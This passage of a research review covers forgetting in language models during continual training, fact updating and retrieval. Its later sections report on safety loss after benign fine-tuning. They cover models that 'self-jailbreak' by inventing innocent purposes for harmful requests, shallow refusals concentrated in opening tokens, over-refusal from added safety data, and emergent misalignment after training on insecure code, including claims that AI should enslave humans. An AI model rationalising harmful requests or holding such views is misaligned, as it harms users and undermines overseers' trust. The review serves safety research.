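Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, suspected that earlier tests had been too easy, because some used datasets years older than the models, whose pretraining may have included similar material. They built a sequence of five recent tasks for models that read images and text: medical questions, navigation, mathematics, puzzles and financial charts. The table gives results for Qwen3-VL-4B, in per cent. The second and third columns are averages over the five tasks. The last is an average over 11 other benchmark scores, on which the model averaged 59.5% before training on the sequence.

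| Training | Right after each task | End of sequence | Other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 62.8 | 40.3 | 44.9 |
| GRPO | 59.3 | 48.5 | 53.1 |
| GSPO (a newer method) | 70.1 | 55.9 | 50.9 |
| CPO (their method) | 69.7 | 67.3 | 64.3 |

Models trained with reinforcement learning forgot less than those trained with supervised learning, but they still lost 14 points on their tasks with GSPO and 11 with GRPO. This fits the simulation in which reinforcement learning led to forgetting when the new target was far away.

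Luo and colleagues also tested GRPO with a penalty on KL divergence, measured on the new task's inputs. Across three sizes of model, the penalty consistently made the models worse at new tasks and did not reliably improve their final accuracy. They argue that the penalty looks at the wrong inputs, and prove a bound that uses the old ones:

$$|\eta_{old}(\tilde\pi) - \eta_{old}(\pi)| \;\le\; B\,\sqrt{\tfrac{H}{2}\,\bar{D}}.$$

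Here $\eta_{old}$ is the average reward on the old task, $\tilde\pi$ is the model just after learning that task, and $\pi$ is the current model. $B$ is the range of the reward, $H$ is the maximum length of an answer in tokens, and $\bar{D}$ is the average KL divergence per token between the two models, measured on the old model's answers to old questions. With rewards between 0 and 1, answers of 100 tokens and a divergence of 0.0002 per token, the average reward can change by at most $\sqrt{50 \times 0.0002} = 0.1$. The bound loosens quickly for long answers, so it is more a reason to look at the old inputs than a practical guarantee.

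Their own method, CPO, stores no old data. It finds the parameters that moved most during earlier tasks and penalises further movement in them. Protecting the same number of randomly chosen parameters left final accuracy at 56.2%, about the same as GSPO alone. So although weight regularisation hardly helped on the digit pairs without task labels, this form of it can work well in a large model when it protects the right parameters. CPO also kept the outputs on old tasks much closer to the earlier model's than GSPO did.

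As with Learning without Forgetting, the choice of inputs may explain much of the disagreement between these studies. Marek and colleagues applied their penalty to text that resembled the old training data and nearly eliminated forgetting, while Luo and colleagues applied theirs to the new task's inputs. Padmanabhan and colleagues also added a KL penalty to ordinary training on new documents and found about as much forgetting as without it.

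### Whether lost abilities are erased

Some of the early networks that failed every old item relearned them quickly, so they had retained information that their scores didn't show. *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference* (Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan, 2024) proposes a similar explanation for language models. In Chen and colleagues' summary, a language model contains a mixture of behaviours and infers from the prompt which one to use. Further training can make it infer the wrong one, and a carefully chosen prompt can bring the old ability back. For instance, a model that has just been trained on geometry might treat a word problem about trains as a geometry problem, although it could still do the arithmetic.

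In a recent study, Padmanabhan and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.9 between how much an ability had improved during a model's post-training, the stage that teaches it to follow instructions and reason, and how much it fell after ordinary fine-tuning on new documents. Instruction following, mathematics and coding fell most, while abilities that came mainly from pretraining barely changed. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning pushes a model back towards its behaviour before post-training. This pattern is easier to explain if new training weakens a learned habit of answering than if it selectively deletes mathematical knowledge.

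Supervised training can also weaken a model's habit of reasoning at length before it answers. Shenfeld and colleagues trained Olmo-3-7B-Think, which has this habit, on medical questions whose training answers contained no reasoning. Its responses shrank from about 4,600 tokens to 3,300, and its accuracy on the medical questions fell from 31.2% to 23.5%. When trained with SDFT instead, it wrote about 4,200 tokens per response and scored 43.7%.

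Later training on related material can restore some of the performance a model has lost. In the schema experiment, the Qwen model's algebra score fell from a peak of about 49% to 37%, then rose to 40% by the end of the sequence. Liu and colleagues think it recovered because the later subjects involved procedures from algebra.

A prompt that fails to restore an ability doesn't prove that the ability is gone, because another prompt might have worked. Even if an ability is recoverable, users who don't know the right prompt can't use it. Liu and colleagues don't report trying a new prompt or a little retraining to reverse the Qwen model's drop on GSM8K. If a reworded prompt or a few hundred practice problems restored the score, then training on competition mathematics would have made the model's grade-school arithmetic harder to access without erasing it.

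## When the right answer changes: Wikipedia facts from month to month

In the cases so far, the model's old answers to old inputs were still correct. When a fact changes, a model that keeps its old answer is wrong. Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, asked Llama 2 who governed Pennsylvania in 2024. Its answer was Wolf, who was governor when its training data ended in September 2022, but Shapiro had since taken over.

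Methods that prevent forgetting can hold such an answer in place. A replay memory with the stored answer "Wolf" trains the model to repeat it. Distillation pulls the same way, as a short calculation shows. Suppose a model trains on the new answer and also has a distillation penalty of weight $\lambda$ on the same question. For each possible answer $i$, let $e_i$ be 1 for the new correct answer and 0 for the others, $q_i$ the old model's probability and $p_i$ the new model's. The total loss is

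$$-\sum_i e_i \log p_i \;-\; \lambda \sum_i q_i \log p_i,$$

and it is smallest when

$$p_i = \frac{e_i + \lambda q_i}{1+\lambda}.$$

If the old model gave Wolf 90% and Shapiro 5%, then with $\lambda = 1$ the trained model gives Wolf 45% and Shapiro 52.5%. With $\lambda = 2$, it gives Wolf 60% and Shapiro 37%, so its top answer is the outdated one. Most methods apply the penalty to other questions, so the conflict arises only through shared parameters.

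### Eight ways to update one model

Harrington, Saxena and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, compared eight update methods on Qwen3-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters. Every method got the same data in the same order. The methods belong to four families:

- Prompt methods (GEPA and ACE) leave the weights alone and rewrite the instructions that the model reads before each question.
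- Supervised methods (plain fine-tuning and SDFT, in which the teacher is a copy of the model that sees a demonstration) change the weights by training on answers.
- Reinforcement learning methods (GRPO and SDPO) change the weights according to how well the model's own answers score.
- Context compression methods (Cartridges and In-place TTT) condense documents into a small store. Cartridges trains a block of memory that the model reads before each question, with its weights frozen. In-place TTT adjusts some weights while the model reads an input and resets them afterwards.

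To test changing facts, the researchers took four snapshots of Wikipedia, from 20 November 2025 to 1 February 2026, and extracted the facts that differed between each snapshot and the next. Each of the three periods supplied 500 changed facts for training and 50 for testing. The researchers used another 50 facts that never changed to test what the model forgot, and excluded them from the training data for the methods that train the weights.

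Each question was only a subject and a relation, such as "São Paulo twinned administrative body", with the expected answer "Buenos Aires". An answer counted as correct if its word overlap with the expected answer, $F_1 = 2PR/(P+R)$, was at least 0.5. Here $P$ is the share of words in the model's answer that match the expected answer, and $R$ is the share of words in the expected answer that match the model's. "City of Buenos Aires" would pass, with $P = 0.5$, $R = 1$ and $F_1 \approx 0.67$. The model answered every question eight times, and the score is the average share of correct answers.

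| Method | Changed facts | Unchanged facts |
|---|---|---|
| GEPA | Highest of all: 18% after the first period, 24% after the third | Fell from 32% to 26% |
| ACE | Gained, but less than GEPA | Fell, but less than GEPA |
| GRPO | 1.6 points above the untrained model on average, 6.2 in the second period | Did not fall as changed facts improved |
| SDFT | Struggled to learn them | Fell from about 30% to 15% |
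| SDPO | Struggled to learn them | Fell, but less than SDFT |
| Cartridges | 0.8 points below the untrained model on average | Almost steady |
| In-place TTT | Within a few points of the untrained model | Almost steady |

GEPA did best on changed facts because it could write them straight into the prompt. But its optimiser was rewarded only on changed facts, so nothing stopped it from deleting or altering text that helped with unchanged facts. Harrington and colleagues call this kind of failure, in which updating some facts damages others that never changed, "catastrophic memorizing". Ordinary tests miss this form of forgetting because they cover earlier training tasks, not the knowledge surrounding an update.

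SDFT did worst on the unchanged facts. Harrington and colleagues think it corrupted them by mixing the new facts with its own previous beliefs.

### What remains after cleaning the test

A second version of the test casts doubt on part of this result. Many Wikipedia edits reformat an entry or reorder a list without changing any fact. São Paulo has many twin cities, for instance, so a different one at the top of the list doesn't make the old answer wrong. For the second version, Harrington and colleagues kept only types of fact with a single checkable answer, used a language model to discard cosmetic edits, and gave partial credit for partly correct answers.

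The damage to unchanged facts then disappeared for SDFT and SDPO, whose scores stayed level with the untrained model's. Plain fine-tuning and SDFT still failed to learn the changed facts, and only SDPO and GRPO improved on them. SDPO scored 0.22 in the last period, compared with 0.17 for the untrained model, and GRPO ended at about the same score as SDPO after a dip in the second period. So the evidence that self-distillation leaves outdated facts in place is stronger than the evidence that it corrupts correct ones.

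Even the differences that remained are small for a test of this size. With 50 questions, a score near 20% has a standard error of almost 6 points if each question is marked right or wrong, and the cleaned test used one random seed. The weight-training methods also made only about 16 updates per period, at low learning rates, because larger updates made the models collapse, so plain fine-tuning may have learned nothing because it hardly changed the model.

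The study lists the 500 training facts and the 50 test facts separately. If they don't overlap, no method that trains the weights could have learned the tested facts directly, and any gain would have to come from related facts or a better answer format. GEPA had an advantage because its optimiser received rewards on the validation facts. Cartridges had another because its documents included the articles about the unchanged facts. The model knew only about a third of the unchanged facts at the start, so it probably had no old answer to replace for many of the changed facts.

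GRPO's gains are probably modest because it learns nothing from a question when all eight answers it compares are wrong and score the same. A model that gives the right answer with probability $s$ is right at least once in eight attempts with probability $1-(1-s)^8$, which is 57% for $s = 0.1$ but only 8% for $s = 0.01$. A model will rarely guess the name of a new officeholder who was not in its training data.

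### The opposite result on unrelated tasks

In another experiment, Harrington and colleagues trained the same model on tool use, then on questions about financial reports, then on biology, with 500 examples of each. These tasks are unrelated, so learning one gives no reason to change an answer in another. SDFT was the only method that ended at or above its starting level on all three.

SDFT's training targets come from the model itself, which plausibly explains both results. The targets stay close to the model's existing outputs, and this protects tool use while the model learns biology. But when a new fact contradicts the model's memory, the teacher has to follow the demonstration instead, and any probability it still gives the old answer passes to the student. The facts about 2025 disasters, which SDFT taught well, did not contradict the model's memory.

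Each of the three tasks required a different answer format, and a correct answer in the wrong format scored zero. A method could therefore appear to forget finance when the model had only started writing its answers in the biology task's format.

### Slow drift, and changes an agent makes itself

Some relationships between input and answer change gradually, and each example is only weak evidence of the change. Harrington and colleagues trained the model, one year at a time, on the annual reports that US companies filed from 2015 to 2020 to predict whether each company's shares would rise or fall over the next 30 days. Phrases that predicted gains before the pandemic may not have predicted them afterwards.

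The untrained model was right about half the time. SDFT stayed at 50% on past years, but its accuracy on future years rose to about 62%. Cartridges stayed between 55% and 58% on both. GRPO got worse, probably because a noisy reward often reinforced the wrong answer. GEPA produced generic advice about financial analysis that did not help with later years. SDFT's gain on future years is uncertain because, by the end of the sequence, 2020 was the only future year left, and accuracy from pure guessing would vary by about 7 points on its 50 filings.

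An agent can also change the right answer through its own actions. In a simulated Gmail account, an agent might have to create a label, rename it, and then apply it to a message under the new name. Harrington and colleagues tried only two update methods in this setting. Notes from earlier attempts, collected with ACE, raised a 32-billion-parameter model's success on three-step chains from 32.4% to 46.5%. The 8-billion-parameter model failed every chain of three or more steps until the researchers trained it on a larger model's successful attempts. It then completed 40% of three-step chains, 20% of five-step chains and 6.7% of ten-step chains.

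The agent could see all its earlier steps, so it did not need to store the new label name in its weights. It had to find the latest state in a long record and use it, which it did less reliably as the record grew. The researchers also built the ACE notes from 25 to 30 chains without holding any out, so some of the gain may be specific to those chains.

Harrington and colleagues warn that the methods might rank differently on larger models or on models that reason before answering. They also adapted some methods to fit the common protocol. SDPO, for example, was originally a self-distillation method, but in their version the model trained on pairs of better and worse answers.

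### Telling a changed fact from a changed input

A learner could keep its answers under domain shift and replace them under concept change if it could detect which had occurred, but that often requires correct answers for the new data. If the correct answers change but the input distribution and the model don't, the distribution of the model's outputs doesn't change either. A monitor that uses only inputs and outputs will therefore raise an alarm exactly as often as it would if the correct answers had stayed the same.

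In *When to Trust a PFN*, Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) showed this with a monitor for TabPFN, a model that classifies rows of a table. They measured detection by AUROC, the probability that the monitor ranks a changed batch of data above an unchanged one, where 0.5 is guessing. Swapping the correct labels while leaving the inputs alone cut accuracy by 52 to 98 points across ten datasets. On nine of them, AUROC stayed within 0.03 of its value for unchanged data. The exception was a dataset where their sampling had slightly altered the inputs as a side effect.

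When they changed the proportions of the classes instead, accuracy barely moved, but the monitor reached at least 0.92 on seven of the ten datasets. It responded to changes in the inputs whether or not they reduced accuracy. Explanations of the model's predictions don't solve the problem either. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) gives an example in which the relationship between features and answers changes, but comparing explanations doesn't reveal the change.

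The answers given with new data can reveal concept change, but they can also contradict what a learner has learned for other reasons. The old or new answer may be wrong, or the learner may have relied on a shortcut, such as "blue means yes" in ConCon. A learner that mistook the shortcut's failure for concept change would replace it with another shortcut instead of looking for a rule that fits both tasks.

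Dates resolve many of these cases. If two Wikipedia snapshots taken a month apart give different answers to the same question, that is good evidence that the fact changed, once cosmetic edits are removed. But the questions in Harrington and colleagues' test contained no date, so a model that had learned both answers had no basis for choosing the expected one.

A language model's internal activations may also indicate which facts have gone out of date. Elbadry and colleagues collected 3,511 questions about officeholders, coaches, chairs and owners, with the dates when each answer changed. They trained a linear probe on the activations of six models to predict whether a fact had changed since the model's training data ended. On facts not used to train it, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.93. Methods based on the model's confidence or on signs that its answer was wrong stayed near chance,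 at 0.49 to 0.56.

The models could not have read about changes that happened after their training data ended, so the probe presumably picks up signs that a fact was due to change, such as how long someone had already held a post. It can flag an answer as doubtful but cannot supply the new one.

### Looking facts up instead

A developer can avoid the conflict between old and new facts by leaving the weights alone and giving the model current information when it answers. The survey *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) counts this as continual learning because a system's abilities can accumulate in the software around the model as well as in its parameters. The usual method is retrieval, in which the system searches a store for entries related to the question and adds them to the prompt. GEPA also changes the prompt, but it uses the same text for every question, so a change made for one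 fact can affect the answers about all the others.

Thede, Roth and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs*, compared retrieval with weight updates on 506,035 questions and answers about changes to Wikidata between February and July 2024. They used five models with seven or eight billion parameters. With retrieval, the models answered the stored questions almost perfectly and got 79% right when the questions were reworded. Retrieval at most doubled the time needed to answer.

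Methods that edit selected weights did far worse. Three of them, ROME, R-ROME and MEMIT, broke the model within a few hundred edits. Ordinary fine-tuning worked for about the first 100,000 updates, and then its performance declined. It held up much better and largely avoided forgetting when the researchers blended each round's changes into the previous ones with a weight of 0.25.

Retrieval has its own form of forgetting. As the store grew, accuracy on reworded questions about older facts fell because more irrelevant entries competed with the right one. Accuracy on questions that combine two facts hardly improved. For example, to answer "Which company makes the product that podcasts are named after?", a system has to find that podcasts are named after the iPod and that Apple makes the iPod, but the question mentions neither the iPod nor Apple. The system retrieved both facts for only 10%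 of such questions. Even with both facts in the prompt, the models often failed to combine them.

Small, controlled experiments also favour keeping facts in the prompt. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on twenty invented facts, one after another. One was that a metal called zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. The model ended up answering 1% of questions about earlier facts correctly when each fact's training data repeated the same statement, and 46% when the data consisted of 24 varied examples. With the fact in its prompt, the original model got 91%, although the grading was more lenient. In *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?* (2026), a model of the same size recalled 83% of 30 facts from its prompt. After the facts were trained into its weights, it recalled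 all of them in the original wording but only half when the question was rephrased.

In the experiment by O'Neill and colleagues, retention of a fact depended most on how later facts were trained. Using varied examples for later facts raised retention of an earlier fact by 38 points, while using varied examples for the earlier fact itself made no clear difference. Even among facts that the model could no longer answer any question about, a median of 69% of the original rise in the statement's probability remained.

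These two experiments give the model exactly the fact it needs, which a retrieval system can't always do. A retrieval store also has to contain the fact, and someone has to keep it current.

Updating the weights works better with large amounts of varied text. In *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026) continued the original training of six models of one to eight billion parameters, using educational web pages collected after the models' training data ended. They tested the models on questions drawn from daily news. Scores on questions about events after the old cutoff rose for five of the six models, by 0.043 on average on a scale from 0 to 1. Scores on earlier events also rose for five of the six, by 0.027, and general abilities hardly changed.

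The web crawler had visited 60–70% of the addresses before, so much of the new data was old, and training on it acted as accidental replay. The averages also don't show how many individual answers were lost. On multiple-choice questions about recent events, a seven-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model corrected 11.8% of its answers but got another 6.0% wrong that it had previously got right. Some of these changes are probably due to guessing. The figures also come from the best of several learning rates for each model, which makes the method look somewhat better than it is. Because the news questions are mostly about new events, they don't show how reliably further training replaces an answer the model already has.

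Retrieval and weight updates can work together, and a system doesn't have to look up everything. *Online Domain-aware LLM Decoding for Continual Domain Evolution* (2026) describes a system that combines the model's next-word predictions with predictions from a searchable store of recent text, without changing the model's weights. A system could also use the probe from Elbadry and colleagues to decide when to consult an outside source. In a simulation where the system could check only 20% of its answers, choosing them with the probe caught 63% of the outdated facts, compared with 49% when choosing by how often that kind of fact usually changes and 45% when choosing by the model's uncertainty.

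## Safety behaviour after training on harmless data

Developers train chat models to decline harmful requests, such as requests for help with fraud, and declining is still the right answer after a model learns to summarise news or solve maths problems. Unlike changed facts, harmful requests usually don't appear in the new training data. When they don't, neither the training error nor tests of the new skill show that the model has begun to comply with them.

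### Refusals after one harmless update

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, measured how training on harmless data affects the safety behaviour of two chat models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat. They trained each model for one pass through public datasets that developers use to make models more helpful. Alpaca and Dolly contain everyday instructions with answers, and LLaVA-Instruct contains questions about images.

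Before and after this training, the researchers gave the models 330 harmful requests from 11 categories that Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies prohibit. GPT-4 scored the harmfulness of each reply from 1 to 5. The table shows the percentage of replies with the most harmful score.

| Model | Training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5 | 31.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5 | 23.9 |
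| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3 | 16.1 |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6 | 12.1 |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0.0 | 18.8 |

Refusals weakened more in some categories than in others. Requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning were consistently among the most affected.

Qi, Zeng and colleagues suggest two possible causes, catastrophic forgetting and a conflict between being helpful and being harmless. In the second case, a dataset in which the model always does what the user asks may teach it to comply in general, so the new data affects refusals even though it contains no harmful requests.

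*Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) reports a similar problem in newer models that write out their reasoning before answering. After harmless training on maths or code, several of them, including versions of DeepSeek-R1 and Phi-4, complied with more harmful requests. They identified a request as harmful but then made up an innocent purpose for it, for example that the user was a security professional testing a shop's defences.

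### Several updates in a row

In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) fine-tuned three models on three harmless tasks in sequence: writing code, summarising German texts and answering science questions. They used 5,000 examples per task and tried all six orders. The table shows the percentage of 240 harmful requests that the models fulfilled, according to an automated judge.

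| Model | Before | After three updates, average | Range over the six orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 52.1 | 68.7 | 57.9–76.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | 5.8 | 33.5 | 19.6–52.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.1 | 8.5 | 5.8–15.4 |

Every training order left every model more compliant than it started, but the effect of each update depended on what came before it. Science questions raised Llama's compliance rate only to 10.4% when they came first, but Llama finished at 47.7% on average when they came last.

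A standard forgetting table would have shown almost none of this, because average scores on the earlier tasks fell by no more than 2.3 points. Llama also improved by refusing fewer harmless requests that merely sound dangerous. On a difficult set of these, its refusal rate fell from 72% before the updates to 12% afterwards. The updates therefore seem to have made Llama more compliant in general, as the second explanation predicts.

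Safety behaviours other than refusal also decline. In *SafeAnchor*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on medicine, then law, then code. Over the three updates, the model's safety score, an average of refusal rate, truthfulness and freedom from social bias, fell from 91.4 to 43.6.

### Updates that left refusals intact

Some harmless updates do little damage to a model's safety behaviour, depending on the model and the data. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, trained a seven-billion-parameter Gemma model on summaries of dialogues, database queries or the word problems in GSM8K. Its rate of harmful replies rose from 1.8% to between 2.0% and 2.9%, depending on the dataset. Llama-2-7B-Chat's rate rose from 1.5% to 23.4% after training on the summaries, 15.4% after the database queries and 3.3% after GSM8K.

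Training on GSM8K did far more damage in *Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani and colleagues, 2025), which also used a Llama 2 model with seven billion parameters. The model complied with 66.0% of harmful requests after training on GSM8K, 46.4% after training on code and only 6.2% after training on the sentiment of film reviews.

Qi, Panda and colleagues started from Meta's chat model, which Meta had trained extensively to be safe, while Alssum and colleagues started from the raw model and trained it on 10,000 safety examples. Less extensive safety training may be easier to undo, but the two studies also used different training settings, test requests and judges, so comparing them doesn't settle whether it is. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports substantial losses of safety after training on GSM8K in two models that their developers had already made safe, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, so a developer's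 own safety training doesn't guarantee that a model will stay safe.

### Safety training that mainly shapes the first words

Qi, Panda and colleagues argue that refusals are fragile because safety training mostly changes how a reply begins. Llama-2-7B-Chat opened 96.1% of its replies to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

The opening words of a reply affect whether the rest is harmful, even in models with no safety training. The raw Llama model, which has had none, gave harmful replies to 68.6% of requests, but only 2.1% when its replies were made to start with "I apologize, but I cannot". For the raw Gemma model, the rate fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. Over the course of harmful answers, the KL divergence between the next-word probabilities of raw and safety-trained models was large for the first few tokens and much smaller after that. When a reply had already begun without a refusal,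 the safety-trained models continued it harmfully more than half the time.

A calculation shows why a small change could then do so much damage. Suppose a model opens with a refusal for a share $p$ of harmful requests, and half of its other replies are harmful. The rate of harmful replies is

$$(1-p) \times 0.5,$$

which is 0.5% if $p$ is 99% and 15% if $p$ is 70%. An update only has to make refusing openings somewhat less common.

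Safety training may change only the opening words of a response because, like the blue objects in ConCon, they are a shortcut that is sufficient during training. People who write example answers don't start a harmful answer and then break it off. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal never produces the harmful continuations that would be penalized.

One remedy is to hold the opening words steady during later updates. Ordinary training raises the probability of every token in an example answer. Qi, Panda and colleagues multiply the training signal for token $t$ by

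$$w_t = \frac{2}{1 + r_t^{\beta_t}},$$

where $r_t$ is the current model's probability for that token divided by the original model's. At the start $r_t = 1$, so the weight is 1 and training proceeds as usual. As the token becomes more likely than it was originally, the weight shrinks, and a larger $\beta_t$ makes it shrink faster. They set $\beta_t$ to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. When a token is ten times as likely as it was, the weight is 0.02 for $\beta_t = 2$ and 0.89 for $\beta_t = 0.1$. The table gives the results for Llama-2-7B-Chat, in per cent, with each task measured by its own score.

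| Update | Harmful replies, plain training | Harmful replies, constrained | Task score, plain training | Task score, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue summaries | 23.4 | 3.2 | 51.7 | 50.1 |
| Database queries | 15.4 | 3.2 | 99.1 | 98.5 |
| GSM8K | 3.3 | 2.0 | 41.7 | 37.4 |

The constraint reduced performance most on GSM8K, where safety needed the least protection. It works much like distillation on the new task's inputs, since it keeps the model close to its old outputs only on harmless requests. This probably helps because the way a model begins its reply to one request affects how it begins its replies to others. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) cites later work showing that deliberately designed training data can get round defences that cover only the first words of a reply.

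The alternative is to extend safety training further into the reply. Qi, Panda and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat to return to a refusal even after a reply had started badly. The model then lost less of its safety when they trained it on harmless data, but the safety training lowered its score on a test of general helpfulness from 51.8% to 49.5%. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes staged safety training that suppressed unsafe words between positions 20 and 100 of a reply 2.7 times as strongly as the standard method.

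### Adding safety examples to each update

The most direct remedy is replay, which mixes harmful requests and their refusals into the new data. Qi, Zeng and colleagues added 250, 500 or 1,000 safety examples to Alpaca. GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful replies fell from 31.8% to 21.8%, 19.7% and 22.1% respectively, still far above the 5.5% rate before fine-tuning.

Safety examples can also make a model refuse too much. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023), LLaMA models became substantially safer when safety examples were just 3% of the training data, but with too many, they refused harmless questions that superficially resemble harmful ones, such as how to "kill" a Python process.

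Ruellan and Benavides-Prado measured both effects. They stored 350 harmful requests with refusals and 150 harmless requests that sound alarming with helpful answers, and mixed all 500 into each update. They tried supervised replay of the stored answers, distillation from the original model on the same examples, and both together. The table gives averages over three of the six orders, in per cent. The harmless requests are the difficult set that Llama originally refused 72% of the time. The last column, used in the next part, compares an internal signal with the original model's, with 1 meaning no change.

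| Model | Training | Harmful requests fulfilled | Harmless requests refused | Similarity of refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | None | 52.1 | 13.0 | 1.000 |
| Mistral-7B | Plain | 69.6 | 3.9 | 0.737 |
| Mistral-7B | Supervised replay | 1.0 | 66.4 | 0.718 |
| Mistral-7B | Distillation | 46.7 | 18.1 | 0.976 |
| Mistral-7B | Both | 7.1 | 60.5 | 0.960 |
| Llama-3-8B | None | 5.8 | 72.4 | 1.000 |
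| Llama-3-8B | Plain | 38.3 | 11.1 | 0.891 |
| Llama-3-8B | Supervised replay | 1.2 | 77.2 | 0.827 |
| Llama-3-8B | Distillation | 4.9 | 74.9 | 0.995 |
| Llama-3-8B | Both | 1.4 | 72.3 | 0.992 |

Distillation changed each model's safety behaviour little. Mistral still fulfilled nearly half of the harmful requests, and Llama still refused three quarters of the harmless ones. Supervised replay made both models much safer than the originals but led Mistral to refuse two thirds of the harmless requests. Scores on the three new tasks were about the same across methods, so they don't reflect these refusals. In two of the task orders, the researchers raised the share of harmless requests in Mistral's memory from 30% to 50%. Mistral's refusal rate on harmless requests was then 11 to 15 percentage points lower, and the share of harmful requests it fulfilled was 1 to 6 points higher.

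Alssum and colleagues compared methods on single harmless updates. The first three result columns show per cent compliance with harmful requests, and the last two show how well the model learned the new task.

| Method | After maths | After sentiment | After code | Maths score | Code score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 66.0 | 6.2 | 46.4 | 24.8 | 20.7 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 44.8 | 1.6 | 8.7 | 23.8 | 8.5 |
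| Learning without Forgetting | 2.7 | 2.1 | 4.3 | 20.4 | 18.9 |
| Distillation on stored safety examples | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 22.0 | 18.9 |

Learning without Forgetting did well without storing any safety examples. The version tested here matches the model's last hidden representation instead of its output probabilities. It did much better than on CORe50, perhaps because maths questions and harmful requests are both instructions in English and so rely on many of the same parts of the model. In a separate test, in which a tenth of the maths data was harmful, the model refused only 3.0% of harmless requests, compared with 14.4% after distillation on stored examples. But when a fifth of the data was harmful, compliance with harmful requests rose to 55.6% under Learning without Forgetting and stayed at 3.5% under distillation on stored examples.

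### Recognising harm without refusing it

Restoring refusals takes few examples, which suggests that the model hasn't lost the ability to recognise harm. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, propose that harmless training leaves the model's internal signs of harm in place but disrupts how they affect the reply. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports that models that process speech and sound likewise still detected harm but refused less. The reasoning models that invented innocent purposes also fit this account, as do the language models whose lost abilities came back with a different prompt.

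Refusal is most often linked to a direction in the model's activations, the difference between their average on harmful requests and their average on harmless ones. Preserving this direction during updates seems natural, and *RefusalGuard* reports that a method for preserving the internal structure behind refusals kept models much safer after training on GSM8K, with competitive accuracy.

However, the last column of Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's table shows that the refusal direction is an unreliable guide to whether a model refuses harmful requests. Plain training and supervised replay turned Mistral's refusal direction by about the same amount, yet the model fulfilled 70% of harmful requests after plain training and 1% after supervised replay. Distillation preserved the direction almost perfectly, but Mistral still fulfilled 47%. In Llama, refusals after supervised replay hardly depended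 on this direction any more. Under supervised replay, the representation drifted while the behaviour improved, much as Si and Qin's image networks kept their accuracy while their representations changed.

### Narrow training that changes unrelated answers

Training data that is bad in one narrow way can change a model's answers to ordinary questions. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained an undisclosed security flaw. They then asked eight open questions unrelated to code, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. About 20% of the answers were misaligned, including claims that AI should enslave humans, while the original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1, but weaker models were hardly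 affected.

Betley and colleagues ran three control experiments. A model trained on secure code didn't develop the problem, so training on code in general doesn't cause it. A model trained on the same flawed code didn't develop it either when the user had asked for such code, for example for teaching. Betley and colleagues infer that the apparent intent behind the answers matters more than their content. A model trained to comply with harmful requests did comply, but its answers to ordinary questions didn't go wrong in the same way. The models trained on flawed code that users hadn't asked for usually still refused explicit harmful requests, so they could pass a test of refusals.

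Forgetting can't be the whole explanation, because the effect also appeared in a base Qwen model that had no safety training. Asking for answers in a Python template also raised the rate of misaligned answers, even in models that had seemed normal, much as altered scenes revealed what the robot had forgotten.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that four unrelated kinds of bad training data drew on the same small set of internal directions, which the model had before the training. Blocking these directions during training cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0.0%, and activating them in the model before this training produced misaligned answers at rates of up to 45.4%. These interventions are stronger evidence than a correlation that the directions influence behaviour. Editing the weights after training didn't remove the tendency to give misaligned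 answers.

Two further results suggest that the original model shapes the outcome. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues used a model's activations before the narrow training to predict how misaligned its answer to each question would be afterwards. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training on risky financial advice raised Llama-3.3-70B's misalignment rate from 0.0% to 40.7%. Steering the model towards honesty, with a direction taken from the original model, lowered the rate to between 21% and 24%. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) still describes the cause of such broad effects as an open question.

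Betley and colleagues report that a little further training on good examples, even from a different subject, notably reduces the problem. Mixing good examples into the bad data is less dependable. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* that it sometimes makes the problem worse.

### Testing again after every update

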